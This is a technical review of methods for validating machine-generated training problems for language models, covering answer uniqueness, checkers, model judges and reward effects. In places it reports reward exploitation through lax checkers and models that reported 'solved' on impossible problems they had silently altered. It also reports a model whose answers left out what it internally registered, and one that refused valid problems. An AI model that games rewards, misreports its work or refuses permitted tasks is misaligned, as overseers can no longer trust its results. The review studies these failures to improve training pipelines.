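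*ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing Lean statements. Its tests for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions were wrong about only two of the 47 statements they flagged, but they found just 5–8% of the statements that failed to match the original problem. Most of the mismatches they missed were true and consistent statements. This may not matter for training a prover, since a consistent theorem that differs from the original can still be a good problem. It matters much more if the pipeline uses the proof to certify the answer to the original problem.

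The filter in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* keeps vacuous statements, because its instructions tell GPT-5 mini to label a problem solvable if its premises contradict each other. This label is logically correct and suits a filter meant only to remove impossible problems, but it lets the solver earn rewards by finding errors in the premises. The generator's statements do not go through this filter, so a contradiction that the solver finds in only some attempts could earn the generator a reward as well.

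### Losing hard problems as solvers improve

Construction and exhaustive search do not reject problems for being hard. Formal disproof doesn't either, as long as the pipeline keeps statements it has neither proved nor disproved. If it discards them, it loses true statements at the rate (1 − s)^k, just as a filter based on attempts does.

The share of problems lost by filters based on repeated attempts rises fastest as the solve rate approaches zero. Filters based on a model's judgement can also lose many easier problems. For example, the filter in *FLAMES* rejected 49% of the hardest MATH problems. A filter that uses 16 attempts per problem would lose that share only at a solve rate of about 4%, and would lose less than a fifth at a solve rate of 10%.

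A better solver raises the solve rate of any fixed problem, but training then moves on to harder ones. If the generator targets problems that the current solver gets right one time in eight, a filter that rejects problems with no correct attempt will discard 34% of the valid ones after eight attempts and 12% after 16, however strong the solver has become. It will discard more if an older, weaker model does the screening. The filter is still needed, because the generator may produce more impossible problems as its target difficulty rises.

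Developers can lose fewer hard but solvable problems by setting unsolved ones aside and trying them again with later versions of the solver, as Mistral's team did once for its whole collection. If a solver succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem, 16 attempts have only a 28% chance of producing a solution. If a later version succeeds on 20% of its attempts, another 16 have a 97% chance.

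## How can a problem with several correct answers be found?

The conditions in a problem statement determine a set of correct answers. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, write this set as

Ans(C) = {x ∈ X : x satisfies every condition in C},

where X contains all possible answers and C all the conditions. If the set is empty, the problem is unsolvable. If it has one member, a single stored key is enough. If it has several, a checker that compares submissions with one stored key withholds reward from correct work.

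Suppose a problem has two correct answers and the solver gives each one half of the time. Of eight attempts, about four match the answer key. GRPO gives those four an advantage of 1 and the other four, which are just as correct, an advantage of −1. Absolute Zero's generator would get a reward of about 0.5 for this problem, as with the coin-flip program, so training would encourage more problems of this kind.

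### Different answers and different spellings

1/2 and 0.5 are two ways to write the same number, so a problem with this answer still has only one correct answer. Counting correct answers requires grouping equivalent forms first, and the checker has to accept all of them.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) lists seven ways rule-based checkers misjudge mathematics answers. In one, the key is "3,4,5" and the checker rejects "5, 3, 4", although the order doesn't matter. In another, the key is "C)1000" and the checker rejects "C". Both problems have a single correct answer and a faulty checker. In a third, the key is "5 or 13", but the checker reads only one of the two values in the submission. That problem has one correct answer, the set containing both numbers, if it is worded "find all x", but two if it is worded "find an x".

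A checker can also treat different answers as the same. Sorting the numbers in each answer before comparing them is right for the side lengths of a triangle but wrong for coordinates, because (3, 4) and (4, 3) are different points.

### Searching for a second solution

For many puzzles, a constraint solver can determine whether the answer is unique. A constraint solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist.

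1. Encode the puzzle as constraints and search for a solution.
2. Add a constraint that forbids exactly that solution.
3. Search again. If the search finds another solution, the answer is not unique. If it proves that there is none, the answer is unique.

A small puzzle in *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) shows how this works. Two people live in houses 1 and 2, numbered from left to right. One is a nurse and the other a police officer, one reads fantasy and the other romance, and one plays handball and the other goes bouldering. The puzzle has three relevant clues and two irrelevant ones included as distractions.

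- The police officer lives to the left of the nurse.
- The handball player does not live in house 2.
- The romance reader lives in house 2.

The resident of house 1 determines the resident of house 2, so three true-or-false variables describe every arrangement. Let P mean that the police officer lives in house 1, F that the fantasy reader does, and H that the handball player does. The clues make all three true, and the first search returns that arrangement. No arrangement satisfies both the clues and the added constraint "not (P and F and H)", so the solution is unique.

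Without the handball clue, the first search may return the same arrangement as before. A second search that forbids this arrangement then finds another that satisfies both remaining clues. In it, P and F are true and H is false, so the police officer goes bouldering. A third search that forbids both arrangements finds nothing, so the puzzle now has exactly two solutions.

The added constraint must forbid the combination of values, not each value separately. A constraint that made P, F and H all false would miss the second solution, which shares two of its three values with the first. The constraint should also cover only the requested answer. If the question were "What is the job of the person in house 1?", the weakened puzzle would still have one correct answer, because both arrangements put the police officer there. The search should then forbid the answer "police officer" and ignore the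 hobbies.

Puzzle generators usually ensure that the answer is unique while they build the puzzle. Bruun and Smart's program picks a random solution, then proposes clues that are true of it and keeps only those that reduce the number of possible solutions. Once one solution remains, the program removes each clue in turn and puts it back only if the puzzle would otherwise have more than one solution. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), which trains a model on puzzles, starts from complete solutions and removes digits as long as a constraint solver confirms that the answer is still unique. Both methods guarantee a solution, and neither has to discard an ambiguous puzzle, because the program can add a clue or restore a digit.

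*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a different uniqueness test for logic grids. It repeatedly crosses out values that the clues rule out, and counts the solution as unique if and only if every position has one value left. Puzzles that pass do have a unique solution, but so do some that fail. Many hard Sudoku puzzles, for example, have a single solution even though simple crossing-out leaves several candidates in some squares. As a filter, this test would reject valid puzzles, mostly the harder ones, that a full second search would keep.

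### Errors in the search

Like the exhaustive search for solvable arithmetic puzzles, this search applies to the encoded puzzle, which may differ from the printed one. Bruun and Smart's program has a clue type that places two people with n houses between them, so their house numbers differ by n + 1. They print it as "There are n houses between X and Y" rather than "X lives n houses away from Y", which sounds slightly more natural but is less clear. With n = 2, the encoding puts the two people three positions apart, but many readers of the rejected wording would put them two apart. The constraint solver would still find a single solution, but the answer key would be wrong for the puzzle as those readers understand it.

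A time limit can also stop the search before it reaches a result. With N houses and A kinds of attribute, there are (N!)^A possible arrangements. That is 8 for the puzzle above, about 8 million for four houses with five kinds of attribute, and about 25 billion for five houses with five. Constraint solvers don't try them one by one, but the work still grows quickly. Bruun and Smart left the two largest sizes out of their experiments because generating and evaluating such puzzles would have taken too many resources. The search for a second solution is typically slower than the search for the first, because it has to exclude every remaining arrangement. If the second search runs out of time, the number of solutions is unknown. A pipeline that treats "none found yet" as "none exists" will let ambiguous puzzles through, especially large ones. When a search times out, adding another clue and searching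 again is better than accepting or discarding the puzzle.

Symmetry causes the opposite error. One of the puzzle types in *SAT-RL* (2026) is graph colouring, in which the solver gives each point of a network one of K colours so that connected points differ. Swapping red and blue throughout a correct colouring produces another correct colouring. A triangle with three colours, for example, has six solutions that differ only in how the colours are named. Every solvable colouring problem with at least two colours therefore has a second solution, and a uniqueness filter would discard them all. *SAT-RL* also includes puzzles in which the solver must find a tour that visits every city and returns to the start within a cost limit. If costs are the same in both directions, one route through six cities can be written in 12 ways, because it can start at any city and run either way.

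Developers can break such symmetries in the problem statement, for example by fixing the colours of the triangle's three points or the starting city and direction of the tour. But many colouring and routing problems also have solutions that differ in substance, and for those, changing the checker makes more sense.

### Checkers that accept every correct answer

A checker can test whether a submission satisfies the conditions in the problem statement instead of comparing it with an answer key. In *RLVE* (2025), a collection of puzzle environments for reinforcement learning, the Sudoku checker tests whether a submitted grid follows the rules, because a puzzle may have many solutions. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes both a program that produces many problems of one kind and this kind of checker for all of them.

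Sharing a checker across problems saves work, but a mistake in it affects every problem. For example, a Sudoku checker might test the rows, columns and boxes but not whether the submission keeps the digits printed in the puzzle. A solver could then earn full reward on every puzzle by submitting the same completed grid, which a single-answer key would never allow. Replacing a key with such a checker reduces the risk of penalizing correct answers but increases the risk of rewarding wrong ones.

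The form of the problem affects how hard the checker is to write. A checker for "find the shortest tour" would need the shortest length to compare against. *SAT-RL* sets a limit on the tour's length instead, so the checker only has to confirm that the route is complete and add up the distances. The limit must be achievable, or the problem has no correct answer.

Absolute Zero's input-finding problems accept any correct answer, which the generated program checks. If the program returns the length of a word and the required output is 3, "cat" and "dog" both earn the reward. So many answers can be correct that the problem is trivial. For example, if the program returns the remainder of a number divided by 2 and the required output is 1, any odd number is correct. Such a problem is valid, but the generator gets no reward for it if the solver always gets it right.

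Programming contests call a checker of this kind a special judge. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the contest website Codeforces. The program receives a list of stick lengths and must choose four sticks that form an isosceles trapezoid, or print −1 if that is impossible. With sticks of length 4, 4, 6, 6 and 7, any four will work. This gives three different selections of lengths, and the program can print each selection in any order, so a stored key would match only one of 30 correct outputs.

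The judge for this problem must check that the list contains the four sticks, that two of them are equal and can serve as legs, and that the other two differ by less than twice the leg length. An answer of −1 is harder to judge because the judge must determine whether a trapezoid exists. If it relies on a reference solution that wrongly prints −1, it will reward submissions with the same mistake. A submission that contains a valid trapezoid shows that the reference is wrong, so a good judge checks the submission before using the reference and reports any contradiction.

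In Absolute Zero's program-writing problems, the examples alone never determine the program. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Doubling the input and raising 2 to the power of the input both fit. A third example, 3 → 6, rules out the second rule. A program that merely lists the visible answers also fails on the examples that Zhao and colleagues hide from the solver.

Hidden examples narrow the set of programs that the checker accepts, but the solver can't use them to choose a program. If 3 → 6 is hidden, a solver that chose powers of 2 loses its reward even though its program fits everything it received. The problem is fair only if the visible examples and the accompanying message, such as "double the number", together determine the hidden outputs. Absolute Zero does not check its messages, so reasonable programs probably lose the reward on some of its problems.

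### Restricting the form of the answer

Constraint solvers and special judges take effort to set up, so many pipelines use simpler rules. One rule keeps only problems with whole-number answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used it when building a test set of hard mathematics problems, to avoid problems with several valid answers and answers that are lists whose order does not matter. They also removed multiple-choice questions, questions containing Chinese characters and questions that refer to images. Together, these rules cut the pool from 53,682 problems to 34,515, a loss of 36%. The published counts do not show how much of that loss came from the whole-number rule.

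The rule reliably avoids disputes over fractions, formulas and lists. It is a poor test of uniqueness because it checks only the stored key, not whether other answers are also correct. The earlier example, "find an integer whose square is 9", would pass with its key of 3, even though −3 is also correct. The rule also discards sound problems whose answers are fractions or expressions.

Rewriting a problem often works better than discarding it. A pipeline can ask for the larger of two solutions, the sum of all solutions, or p + q when the answer is the fraction p/q in lowest terms. Each of these questions has a single whole-number answer. The new answer key must be correct for the new question, which for a sum requires knowing every solution.

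### Agreement between programs or solvers

Yang and colleagues removed all special-judge problems from their test set, because several correct outputs can make verdicts inconsistent. They then ran ten correct human-written programs for each problem and required them to produce identical outputs on the same inputs. This comparison can catch problems that have several correct answers but that nobody has labelled as such.

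According to the agreement formula for repeated runs, ten independent programs will almost never all agree if each is equally likely to print either of two correct outputs. If 95% of correct programs print the same output, for example because most programmers scan the list from its smallest element, all ten agree 60% of the time. More test inputs help when programs make different choices on different inputs. In 439 of the 500 problems that Yang and colleagues kept, a single input contains several cases, so the outputs differ if the programs disagree on any one case. But more inputs don't help if all ten programs follow the same method. A newly generated problem has no human solutions, and ten programs from one model are likely to share more habits than ten written by different people.

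For problems without programs to compare, a pipeline can check how often a strong solver matches the answer key. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates questions that require web searches, keeps a question if a strong model matches the key in at least one attempt. For scientific questions, *Autodata* (2026) requires at least three matches in four attempts from a strong solver and at most one in four from a weak solver.

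The table shows how often a problem would pass the strong-solver part of each rule with four independent attempts.

| Problem and solver | At least 1 match in 4 | At least 3 matches in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers, solver gives each half of the time | 94% | 31% |
| Two correct answers, solver gives the stored one 90% of the time | over 99.9% | 95% |
| One correct answer, solver finds it 60% of the time | 97% | 48% |

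A single match is evidence that a problem is solvable, but almost no evidence that its answer is unique. The stricter rule rejects most problems with two correct answers that the solver gives equally often, but it misses problems whose second answer the solver seldom gives. It also rejects about half of the sound problems that the solver gets right 60% of the time.

Both rules ignore useful information in the attempts that do not match the key. If a strong solver repeatedly gives the same non-matching answer, the pipeline can test whether that answer satisfies all the problem's conditions. If it does, the problem has a second correct answer, no matter how many attempts matched the key.

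### Search questions written backwards from an answer

Generators often write a web-search question by starting from the answer, such as a little-known person, then collecting facts about that person and turning them into clues without naming anyone. If the facts are right, the intended answer fits the clues. Someone else may fit them too, and a constraint solver can't check this because there is no complete list of people and everything true of them.

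Making the clues harder to look up makes a second answer more likely. Deng, Chen and colleagues replace exact details with vaguer ones, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". The intended answer still fits, but others may fit too. One of their draft questions asked for a government minister who died 61 years after their birth year and belonged to an organisation based in "a certain European capital", but an unrelated person also fitted the clues. The repaired question specified the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, added an approximate founding date for a related organisation, and changed "a region" to "a federated state".

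To measure how often questions have more than one correct answer, Deng, Chen and colleagues had three annotators inspect questions together with their answers and evidence. Among 50 questions that their system had accepted without changes, 94% had a unique answer. Among another 50 drafts that a search agent had at first failed to solve, 72% had a unique answer before repair and 90% afterwards. Because the samples are small, the true share of accepted questions with another answer could be as high as about 17%, compared with the 6% observed. The annotators may also have missed some alternative answers.

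An unsolved draft was much more likely to have a second answer (28%) than an accepted one (6%). A failure to solve a draft is therefore more informative than a failure to prove one of the Lean statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested, because their provers also failed on most of the sound statements. However, the 28% comes only from drafts that the system later repaired, so it may not hold for unsolved drafts in general.

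In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) search directly for other correct answers. Their system starts from a target and finds several clues that each fit many candidates. It lists the candidates for each clue and requires that only the target appear on every list. A model then searches for another entity that satisfies the finished question. If it finds one, the question goes back for another clue. A strong model also has to solve the question from scratch and support the intended answer with sources. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) also describes an independent model that attempts each question and checks whether the question has only one answer.

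Comparing the lists of answers that fit each clue can miss a correct answer if a list is incomplete. Suppose one clue fits Anna, Boris and Clara, and another fits Anna, Boris and David. If the system leaves Boris off the second list, Anna appears to be the only match. The later search may still find Boris, but if the same model compiles the lists and runs the search, it may well overlook him again.

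*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard to questions for testing search agents. One agent looks for alternative answers and for evidence that each satisfies or fails the conditions. Another checks that evidence, and a person reviews the result. A question cannot be accepted until evidence excludes every alternative found, and failing to find evidence about an alternative does not exclude it. This takes considerable work, and in questions whose answers are sets or totals, about 35% of the supporting facts rule something out.

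Even so, the procedure cannot rule out a candidate that the agents never encounter. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that guaranteeing a unique answer would require checking all 553 million documents in their collection. But a pipeline can check every candidate when the question is about a short, fixed list, such as the member states of the European Union.

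## Can a language model tell whether a problem is well posed?

A problem can pass every check that runs code and still be ill-posed because its conditions contradict each other, it lacks necessary information, or it can be read in more than one way. Each problem below has one of these faults.

- "A rectangle has sides of 3 and 5 and an area of 16. What is its perimeter?" The conditions contradict each other, because sides of 3 and 5 give an area of 15.
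- "A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 kilometres. When does it arrive?" The speed is missing.
- "How many whole numbers are there between 3 and 7?" The answer is 3 if the count leaves out 3 and 7 themselves, and 5 if it includes them.

A generator could still write a program for each of these and get the same output on every run. For the rectangle, the program might ignore the area, add the two sides and double the result to get 16.

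*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines missing information by counting answers. A premise is missing if exactly one answer follows when it is included and either none or several follow when it is left out. The only answer to the train question is 11:00 if the speed is given as 60 km/h, and no answer follows if the speed is left out.

Contradictory conditions can produce several answers, as *FlowEdit* (2026) points out, because each consistent subset of the conditions may have its own. Suppose a problem asks for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 5 and an area of 16. Ignoring the area gives 16, ignoring the side of 5 gives about 16.7, and ignoring the side of 3 gives 16.4. If every solver ignores the area, they all answer 16, and a filter based on agreement keeps the problem.

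Finding such faults means interpreting ordinary language, so pipelines usually give the job to a language model.

### MathQ-Verify's five stages

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement of whether a question is well posed into five smaller checks. Its procedure, MathQ-Verify, rejects a question as soon as it fails one of them.

1. Instructions. The text must be a mathematics question. It must not include its own answer or a stray instruction such as "please rewrite this problem".
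2. Language. Spelling, grammar and formatting must not get in the way of reading it.
3. Single conditions. Each condition must make sense by itself, which rules out a negative area.
4. Conditions together. All the conditions must be able to hold at once. "A prime number greater than 10 and divisible by 4" fails, because no such number exists.
5. Completeness. The conditions must determine the answer. "In triangle ABC, angle A is 60° and AB is 5. Find the area" fails, but adding "AC is 5" repairs it.

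For the later stages, a model first splits the question into its separate conditions and goals. A model also makes the judgement at every stage. At the fourth, for example, it judges whether the conditions conflict, whereas a constraint solver would prove whether they do.

### A test set enriched with flawed questions

To test the procedure, Shen and colleagues built ValiMath, a set of 2,147 questions labelled by mathematics experts. The experts found 848 flawed: 300 with contradictions, 171 with a faulty single condition, 115 with missing information, 143 with faulty instructions and 119 with language errors. Questions with faulty instructions or language errors make up 31% of the flawed set. Some of these may be usable after a small edit, since a misspelled word does not always change the answer.

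Five models of different sizes wrote 10,000 questions based on an existing collection. In early trials, fewer than 30% of such questions were flawed, so experts labelling a random sample would have spent most of their time on good ones. The team therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge every question, and chose about 4,000, aiming for three flawed questions for each good one. But the experts judged 60.5% of the final set to be good. If Qwen2.5-72B had called three-quarters of that set flawed, as the team intended, at least 47% of the questions it called flawed were good.

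This selection probably distorts error rates measured on ValiMath. A model had already wrongly flagged many of its good questions as flawed, so other models may reject them more often than they would ordinary good questions. Its flawed questions are disproportionately ones that a model had correctly flagged, which makes the false-accept rate look too low.

Shen and colleagues compared the five stages with simply asking the same model whether a question is correct. Their published scores imply that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, accepted about 30% of the flawed questions when asked directly and 16% with the five stages, while keeping 69% of the good questions either way. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted about 31% of the flawed questions under both methods, but the stages raised the share of good questions it kept from 76% to 86%.

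The paper's main measure, the F1 score, is a poor guide for choosing a filter. F1 combines the share of accepted questions that are good with the share of good questions that are accepted. Qwen2.5-72B scores 80.8 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 76.8, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepts about 64% of the flawed questions. Its F1 score is high because it accepts nearly everything and most questions in the set are good.

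### Judges that make the same mistakes

Shen and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several models, each using the five stages. The last column of this table applies their error rates to a pool in which 10% of questions are flawed.

| Rule for accepting a question | Flawed questions accepted (of 848) | Good questions kept (of 1,299) | Flawed share after filtering, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
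| DeepSeek-R1 accepts | 137 (16%) | 895 (69%) | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini-2.5-Pro accepts | 208 (25%) | 1,029 (79%) | 3.3% |
| Both of them accept | 95 (11%) | 815 (63%) | 1.9% |
| Three models all accept | 75 (9%) | 799 (62%) | 1.6% |
| Four models all accept | 59 (7%) | 696 (54%) | 1.4% |
| Five models all accept | 54 (6%) | 660 (51%) | 1.4% |

The table does not list Gemini-2.5-Pro alone, but its result follows from the second and third rows. The 208 flawed questions that at least one model accepts, plus the 95 that both accept, equal the sum of the two models' separate totals. Subtracting the other model's 137 leaves 166 flawed questions accepted by Gemini-2.5-Pro.

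If the two models made their mistakes independently, both would accept 848 × (137/848) × (166/848) ≈ 27 flawed questions. They both accept 95, about three and a half times as many. Gemini-2.5-Pro accepts 69% of the flawed questions that DeepSeek-R1 accepts, but only 10% of those that DeepSeek-R1 rejects.

The models also reject many of the same good questions. Both reject 270 of them, compared with about 109 if their errors were independent.

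The judges may share blind spots. As with programs that fail on the same tests, some cases may also be harder for every judge, or the experts' labels may be wrong. Some shared acceptances may be harmless because the problem's only fault is a misspelling. The published counts do not separate these causes.

Extra judges add little. If a generator writes 1,000 questions and 100 are flawed, DeepSeek-R1 alone removes about 84 flawed questions and 280 good ones. Keeping only the questions that all five models accept removes about 10 more flawed questions, but also 163 more good ones. If two judges had the individual error rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro but made their errors independently, they would keep 50% of the good questions, and only 0.7% of the remaining questions would be flawed. The five real judges keep about as many good questions, but the flawed share is twice as high.

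### Faults that models overlook

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang et al., 2025) sorts faulty questions into four types: expression errors, which make the text unclear or ungrammatical; missing conditions; contradictions; and unrealistic questions, whose answers make no sense in practice, such as 2.5 people. An unrealistic question can still have exactly one correct answer, so a training pipeline may not need to remove it.

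The test has 2,000 good questions and 500 of each faulty type. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best of 14 models was right about 76% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but one comparison still suggests that being better at solving problems does not make a model better at judging them. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which was trained specially for mathematics, classified 68–69% of questions correctly, while the general-purpose version of the same size classified 72–74% correctly.

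OpenAI's o1 wrongly accepted a question that gave an angle as either 30° or 45°, although the other conditions fixed it at a different value. The model treated the two values as a reasonable choice and checked individual steps, but it never compared that choice with all the other conditions together.

Contradictions and missing conditions are also hard to repair. When Liang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to correct faulty questions, it fixed 94% of the unrealistic ones and 90% of those with expression errors, but only 56% of those with contradictions and 52% of those with missing conditions. Telling it the type of fault raised the last two figures by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A pipeline can therefore reasonably rewrite unclear sentences, but it should usually replace a question whose conditions are contradictory or missing.

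Some gaps are also harder to detect than others. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. Several models did fairly well when a number was missing, but disrupted qualifiers remained difficult, probably because a sentence that has lost a word such as "distinct" still reads naturally.

Faults that mathematicians make by accident may be harder for models to find than planted ones. For *SOOHAK*, a set of advanced mathematics problems, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept 99 problems they had rejected because of contradictions, missing assumptions or several possible answers. A model got credit only if it identified the fault. The best model, GLM-5, did so in 49% of attempts, GPT-5 in 43% and Qwen3-235B in 3%.

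More reasoning did not help GPT-OSS-120B find faults. With a higher reasoning setting and a longer limit, its rate of finding them at least once in three attempts fell from 61% to 56%, although the share of hard valid problems it solved, measured the same way, rose from 19% to 30%.

### Asking for a solution and asking for a verdict

Newer models can do much better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Two independent numerical methods confirmed the answers to the valid problems and the impossibility of the others. The instructions asked for a solution and let the model report "solved" or "cannot solve", but did not warn that a problem might be faulty. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol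 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Sonnet 5 rejected only three.

A model may find a fault in a problem and still not reject it. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems, yet all 12 replies mentioned the fault. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected problem and reported "solved". In one case, a beam lay on a bed that could push it up but not pull it down. The data implied that the left end would rise by 3.49 millimetres, but the problem gave a measurement showing it 2.84 millimetres lower. Fable 5.1 noted the inconsistency, ignored the measurement and solved the rest. A pipeline that reads only the final status would count this reply as evidence that the problem is valid.

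Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell solvable mathematics problems from unsolvable ones. When they asked Gemma-4-31B to solve unsolvable problems in English, its written verdict matched the probe's in only 27% of cases. The figure rose to 76% when the instructions allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about solvability that its answers often leave out. But with the same instructions, two models adapted to French and Greek also rejected many more solvable problems in those languages.

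Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 and 9 respectively. The new format also reduced the number of valid problems that some models solved, from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8. That drop would matter a lot in an exam, but a filter uses only the model's verdict on whether a problem is valid. Of these three models, only Opus 4.8 rejected any valid problems, and it rejected two of 30.

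These results are much better than those on ValiMath, but a perfect score on only 30 impossible problems is compatible with a false-accept rate of up to about 10%. The problems also came from just five families, each with one type of planted fault, and the valid versions had passed strict checks for ambiguity, so the test set was cleaner than generated problems are.

The verdicts also varied over time. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three early runs, but only 12 in a later one. The researchers could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether the model's verdicts normally varied that much. A pipeline that relies on a hosted model should therefore regularly retest the judge on a fixed set of problems known to be valid or invalid.

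### Recovering a hidden number

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a more specific task. The method starts from an existing problem with a known answer, hides one of its numbers, and has a model rewrite the problem so that the hidden number becomes the answer. For example, "One pen costs 4 dollars. How much do 6 pens cost?" has the answer 24. Hiding the 6 gives "One pen costs 4 dollars, and a customer pays 24 dollars for pens. How many pens does the customer buy?"

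A verifier model then attempts the new problem without seeing the hidden number. It can report "no unique answer" or leakage, which means that the text gives the answer away. Otherwise it must supply an answer, which a program checks against the hidden number. If the problem fails, the system tries again, with another number if necessary. One problem about seating arrangements failed because it named Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, which revealed the hidden number, 3.

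A match is better evidence than a yes-or-no verdict because the verifier has to reach a particular value. It also partly checks the original answer. If the cost of the six pens were wrongly stored as 25 dollars, the verifier could not get 6.

The test can still miss a second answer. If the reversed problem asks for a number whose square is 9 and the hidden number is 3, a verifier that finds only 3 will approve it. A verifier can also approve a contradictory problem by ignoring the condition that conflicts with the others, as Fable 5.1 did with the beam. Using the same model, Gemini-3-Flash, to rewrite and verify the problems unnecessarily raises the risk that both steps will misread a problem in the same way.

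The system produced an accepted problem for 93% to 100% of the originals in six collections. These figures measure how many problems it can produce, not how many are valid, because it retries after a rejection and a careless verifier would produce equally high figures. The test also loses some valid problems, since Zhao, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it discards hard problems the verifier fails to solve.

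### Comparing interpretations

When a problem has more than one reading, solvers may give different answers. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a widely used test that restates the question in several ways, collects answers to each version, and treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. The test can miss ambiguity because a model has to interpret a question before it can restate it. If it takes "between 3 and 7" to include both ends, it may write "from 3 to 7 inclusive" in every version, and all the answers will then agree. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* argues that the detection step should not involve understanding the question at all.

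Solving a question repeatedly in its original wording avoids this problem but misses unusual readings. If a solver chooses the less common reading in 5% of attempts and otherwise makes no mistakes, eight attempts all agree about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Disagreement doesn't prove ambiguity either, because solvers also disagree on hard questions.

Changing the form of a task can reveal an ambiguity that repeated attempts in the same form miss. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has models translate programming tasks into precise specifications in different languages. One task asks whether a second word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside a first word, but does not say what the answer should be if the second word is empty. Most specifications in one language required "true" for that case, while most in the other required "false".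 The specifications within each language agreed strongly, so using only one language would have suggested that the task was clear. This single case does not show how often the comparison works.

The reliability of agreement as evidence also depends on the solver. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) finds that larger, more capable models tend to identify more of a question's valid answers. Weak solvers may therefore agree only because they all missed a second reading. A problem that appears clear when tested with an early solver may also turn out to be ambiguous when tested with a later one.

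A more direct method is to have a model list the plausible readings of a problem and answer each one. If the problem asks how many integers are "between 3 and 7", the answer is 3 without the endpoints and 5 with them, so the problem needs to be stated more clearly. Pipelines can also combine methods. *SynCo* (2026) checks that each problem is well posed, then requires enough independent solutions to support the reference answer.

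### Acting on a judge's verdict

A model judge can examine any problem statement in ordinary language without a reference solution, answer key or tests. No other automatic check covers contradictions, gaps and ambiguous wording in one step. Model judges are also far cheaper than expert labelling. Labelling the 6,000 questions and answers in *MathDebugger* took two months and about $50,000, or roughly $8 each.

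The main drawback of filtering is that it removes some good problems, which is worse if those are mainly the hard ones, as they were with the solvability filter in *FLAMES*. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found that the good questions MathQ-Verify kept had nearly the same mix of difficulty and subject as all the good questions in ValiMath. A judge does not necessarily favour easy problems, but developers should measure whether theirs does.

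Requiring evidence for each rejection would reduce the losses. For a contradiction, the judge can name the conflicting conditions, and a program can often confirm that they conflict. For missing information, the judge can give two cases that satisfy every condition but have different answers. In the triangle with a 60° angle and AB = 5, setting AC to 5 or to 8 gives different areas. For ambiguity, the judge can give two readings and an answer for each.

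Capable models can often supply such reasons. In the first round of Yang and Wang's tests, 13 of the 14 models made a total of 279 rejections, 275 of which named the planted fault. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, and its only stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. A pipeline that required a specific, confirmed defect would have kept all 14 valid problems, but also the 10 impossible ones until another check caught them.

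## What do invalid problems do to training?

The harm an invalid problem does depends on which attempts earn rewards. If none do, the problem wastes computing time. Random rewards mostly slow learning, but if the same mistake keeps earning a reward, the solver learns that mistake. When a generator keeps writing new problems, the number of broken ones can also grow, because they too earn the generator the rewards meant for suitably hard problems.

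### The update from each defect

The table applies GRPO's formula to eight invented attempts at a problem with each defect.

| Defect | Eight attempts | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| No answer can earn reward | 8 wrong | 0 for all |
| Random answer key | 1 wrong answer that happens to match, 7 others | 2.65 for the match, −0.38 for the rest |
| Key that contains a common mistake | 4 with that mistake, 2 correct, 2 wrong in other ways | 1 for the mistake, −1 for the rest |
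| Lax tests | 2 correct, 4 nearly correct, 2 clearly wrong | 0.58 for correct and nearly correct, −1.73 for clearly wrong |
| Second correct answer missing from the key | 4 with the stored answer, 4 with the other | 1 for the stored answer, −1 for the other |

An unsolvable problem wastes only the attempts made on it. If 40% of problems are unsolvable, a pipeline needs about 1.7 times as many attempts to get the same number of useful problems. Some developers accept part of this waste. *sGPO* (2026) mixes some problems that the model failed in all eight trial attempts into every phase of training, so that the model keeps searching for solutions to hard problems. The update from an unsolvable problem is exactly zero only if all failures receive the same reward. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al.) gives −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for one in the wrong format, so the model can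 learn formatting even from an impossible problem.

When a problem's answer key is random, attempts earn the reward only by chance. Over many such problems, the updates roughly cancel out, as long as no kind of answer is more likely to match than another. Each update can still be large, because GRPO gives a lone success a much higher advantage than it gives each of several successes.

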